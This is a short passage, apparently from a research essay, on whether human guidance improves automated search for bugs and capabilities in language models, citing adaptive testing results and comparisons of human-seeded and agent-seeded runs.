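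In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) had a language model suggest tests while a person chose the promising ones and steered the next round. They report that this made users five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing tools did. The users were looking for errors, which are easier to recognize than unsuspected abilities.

Whether people should supply the starting points is less certain. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. However, both groups had a literature survey to draw on and clear scores to guide them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the narrow range of Petri's default starting instructions limited what Petri could find, so a broader range would probably help. For capabilities, people may help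 most by supplying material that no model has seen.

A proper test of a combined design would need to compare people alone, an automated search alone, and both together, each with the same total budget. If the combined group got a full team of people as well as a full automated search, it would probably find more capabilities just because it had more resources.
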